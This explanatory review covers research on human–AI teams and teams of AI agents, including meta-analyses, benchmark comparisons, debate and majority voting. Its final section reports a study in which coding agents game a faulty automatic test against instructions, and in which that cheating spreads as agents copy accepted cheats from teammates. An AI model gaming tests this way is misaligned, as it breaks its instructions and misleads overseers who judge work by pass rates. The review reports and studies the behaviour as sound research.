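Research on human–AI teams compares the team's performance with that of each member alone, a comparison missing from the work on c. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results across tasks, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' g, which is unrelated to the g factor.

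On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average team would outscore about 74% of people working without AI. But teams did worse than the better partner working alone by 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.39.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated this work in October with an almost entirely new set of studies, all using generative AI. AI agents searched the literature, chose the papers and extracted the numbers. The authors checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a full test of reliability. The analysis included 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.35.

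The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the larger shortfall does not show that teams have become worse. It also comes from only 171 results, since most experiments did not test the AI alone. Picking the better partner after the fact also makes the comparison slightly unfair to teams. If a person and an AI are equally good, whichever scores higher in the experiment has probably been lucky. With a standard error of 0.14 for each score, this luck would add about 0.08 to the winner's score on average, too little to explain a shortfall of 0.35.

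### When a team beats its best member

In more than 95% of the human–AI systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. This resembles selection, except that the person chooses which answer to trust in each case instead of assigning whole tasks, so the result depends on how well the person chooses.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each:

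| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identify birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, at least one of them would be right about 88% of the time on hotel reviews and 95% on birds, and a person who always chose correctly between the two answers would reach those scores. On hotel reviews, exactly one would be right in about 48% of cases. To score 69% overall, people must have chosen the right answer in about 60% of these cases, whereas the AI would have been right in 69% of them. On birds, people must have chosen correctly in about 86% of the cases where exactly one was right.

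Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. Their wider results fit this explanation. On average, teams beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was the stronger partner, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. If this pattern holds and people keep making the final decision, teams should beat their best member less often as AI improves.

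Results also depended on the type of task. Teams did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better partner when they chose among fixed options. They did 0.19 standard deviations better when they created something, such as a text or an image, but this gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to share because a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in routine detail.

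Dividing the work in advance would avoid having to choose between two complete answers. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis did this, and their average gain of 0.22 was very uncertain. In the 2026 update, some division of labour was associated with better results compared with both people alone and the better partner, but those experiments may have differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement. Neither analysis could properly count tasks that only the team can do, because each experiment had to include a score for the person working alone.

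Groups with several people and several AI systems may gain more from voting. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI tended to make different mistakes. Adding one AI model to a group of people improved its diagnoses, and so did adding a person to a group of AI models.

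The diagnosis study is the best evidence here of a team crossing a threshold, because the mixed groups outperformed both professionals and machines, but diagnosis from written cases is one narrow skill. The bird-identifying team also beat both partners, but its human members were online crowdworkers, so its 90% may still be below an expert birdwatcher's level. The hotel-review team did much better than the people alone but worse than the AI alone.

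### Teams of AI agents by task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of team. In an *independent* team, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator assigns and checks work. In a *decentralised* team, members debate with one another. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator and some direct communication between members. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, covering 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark.

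| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Structure of that team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Centralised |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | Decentralised |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | Independent |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | Decentralised |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | Hybrid |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Hybrid |

The table shows only the best of four structures for each task, which makes teams look better than they were overall. Across all tasks and structures, the average change was −0.3%, so a team chosen at random would have gained nothing on average.

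Financial analysis suited teams because its parts were largely separate, so agents could divide the labour. One agent could read news about regulation, another could search company filings and a third could study the effects on operations, while the orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up the recipe for a wall, move six blocks into place and craft it in three steps. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the last agent did necessary work, and the messages used computing that the team needed for reasoning. Independent teams did worst at this task, succeeding only 17% of the time.

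Kim and colleagues also report that errors multiply 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how often the final result is wrong. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

If the threshold is success on half of the tasks, the financial teams improved enough to change category, and the Minecraft teams fell below it. But this threshold is arbitrary, and the benchmark scores alone do not show how well a human analyst would do. A rise from 35% to 63% could take a team past entry-level analysts or leave it well below them.

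### A 45% rule

Kim and colleagues concluded from their results that, as a rule of thumb, adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. A strong agent leaves less room for improvement, while coordination still adds overhead. The best teams in the table mostly fit this rule, except on the office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 63% of the time and decentralised teams still did slightly better.

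In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Six models took part in about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers. In each team, one agent talked to the customer and made plans, another used the company's database, and a third gave advice on policy. Teams did 28 percentage points worse than single agents on average. In two cases the single agent was weak enough for the rule to predict that a team would help, but the teams did 13 and 22 points worse. When Yang and Shi removed the limit on computing, these teams at best matched the single agents while writing 5.5 times as much text.

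The team's design caused some of this loss. The planning agent could not see the technical descriptions of the database tools, and when the database agent was ordered to change records, it failed to follow the order exactly about three-quarters of the time. Yang and Shi prepared a fix but did not repeat the full experiment with it. Their study shows that one plausible team design can greatly reduce performance, but not that every team would fail at customer service.

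The statistical result behind the 45% threshold is no longer significant after a correction for the relatedness of results from the same group of tests. Kim and colleagues present the threshold as a practical guide, not a universal law.

### Equal computing budgets

A team may win simply because it uses more computing. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps, but they also report that teams had 1.6 to 6.2 times the token budget of a single agent. (A *token* is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes.)

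Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of tokens for thinking. The questions required several connected facts, such as who a person was and then where that person was born. Except at the smallest budget, the single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with it. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% and debating teams 38.0%. With 100 tokens, the smallest budget, single agents averaged 29.0% and debating teams 37.0%, but Tran and Kiela say neither could reason usefully with so few tokens.

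Their explanation comes from information theory. Suppose a single agent has all the information, while a team passes messages based on the same information. The messages can leave something out but can't add anything about the answer, so an ideal single agent does at least as well as the team. But real models may overlook facts in a long or confusing document, and a team could then do better by dividing the document into manageable parts.

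This argument doesn't apply when each agent starts with different information. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives an example in which agents must determine whether three hidden bits contain an odd or even number of ones. If the bits are random, knowing one or two of them gives no information about the answer, so only an agent that receives all three can work it out. But agents can still fail when they have the necessary information between them. When the paper's experiment split the evidence among agents, debating agents scored lower than they would have by guessing randomly among four answers.

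*PACE* also shows how the choice of baseline can reverse a result. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, models averaged 67.0% when they answered once. Five agents averaged 71.5% after debating, but a majority vote of their answers from before the debate averaged 74.7%. The improvement over a single answer came from having five answers, and the debate reduced it.

Discussion helps if it corrects more mistakes than it causes. Suppose it leads a share a of the agents that were wrong to switch to the right answer, and a share b of those that were right to switch to a wrong one. Average accuracy then falls if it started above a/(a + b). If a is 30% and b is 10%, this threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% accuracy rise to 66%, while agents that start at 90% fall to 84%. A discussion that helps weaker agents can therefore make stronger ones less accurate, because more of the stronger agents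 start with a right answer and could be persuaded to change it.

Debate also uses many tokens, because agents have to read one another's answers. If the question and each answer are equally long, two rounds of debate among five agents use as many tokens as 20 separate answers. Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single models that could answer several times or use a similar budget. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat a single attempt, the team did no better than a model that could make several attempts.

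### Copies and different models

Choi and colleagues' experiments show that copies of one model can be more accurate when they vote. Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some random mistakes cancel out. But the gain was smaller than Condorcet's result would suggest for independent voters. Five independent voters who are each right 67% of the time on yes-or-no questions would reach about 80% by majority vote, compared with 74.7% in the experiments. This comparison is rough because the 74.7% is an average over different models and benchmarks, but it fits the idea that copies tend to find the same questions hard.

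Replacing some copies with different models should help if the new models are about as accurate and make different mistakes. The experiments don't establish how large this gain is. Tran and Kiela built each team from a single model, as did Yang and Shi, and Kim and colleagues in their main comparisons. The diagnosis study supports the principle, but the mistakes of people and AI systems probably differ more than those of two language models. A fair test would compare a team of copies with a mixed team that had equally accurate members and the same budget.

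These results also come from models weaker than the best of late 2026. Stronger models would score above 45% on more of the old benchmarks, so the rule predicts smaller gains from teams on those benchmarks. Teams might remain useful on problems that the new models still usually fail.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents may also make the same mistakes because they copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the automatic tests wrongly rejected correct code. The instructions forbade them from writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

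When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This undermines the protection of voting. If three agents each cheated independently on 7% of problems, at least two would cheat on about 1.4% of them. But if one agent went first and the other two saw its work, they might each cheat 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat and 4% of the time after seeing honest work. At least two would then cheat on about 7% of problems, so the vote would be no safer than a single agent.

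Even in the first round, when the record was still empty and there was no example to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. After Vaid removed it from the team's instructions, only 4 of 68 team members cheated.

Agents might copy a cheat because its acceptance seems to give permission, or because it shows them how to pass the test. Vaid's results support both explanations. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had later reversed the acceptance. But many agents also copied cheats that had never been accepted. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated. Rejecting a cheat is therefore not enough to prevent copying if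 other agents can still read it.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, and one agent in each network always cheated. On one programming problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a different problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

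Honest agents could slow the spread by warning others about the faulty test. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In another experiment, 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Adding such a model to a team could give the other members the warning they need. But a different model may be the honest one in other settings. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

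In these experiments, each agent worked on the whole task and could see the others' work, like voters who could see one another's ballots. Cheating raised the number of tests the agents passed without making their code more correct. An examiner who looked only at that number could conclude that a team had moved into a higher category when its members had only copied the same way of passing a faulty test.
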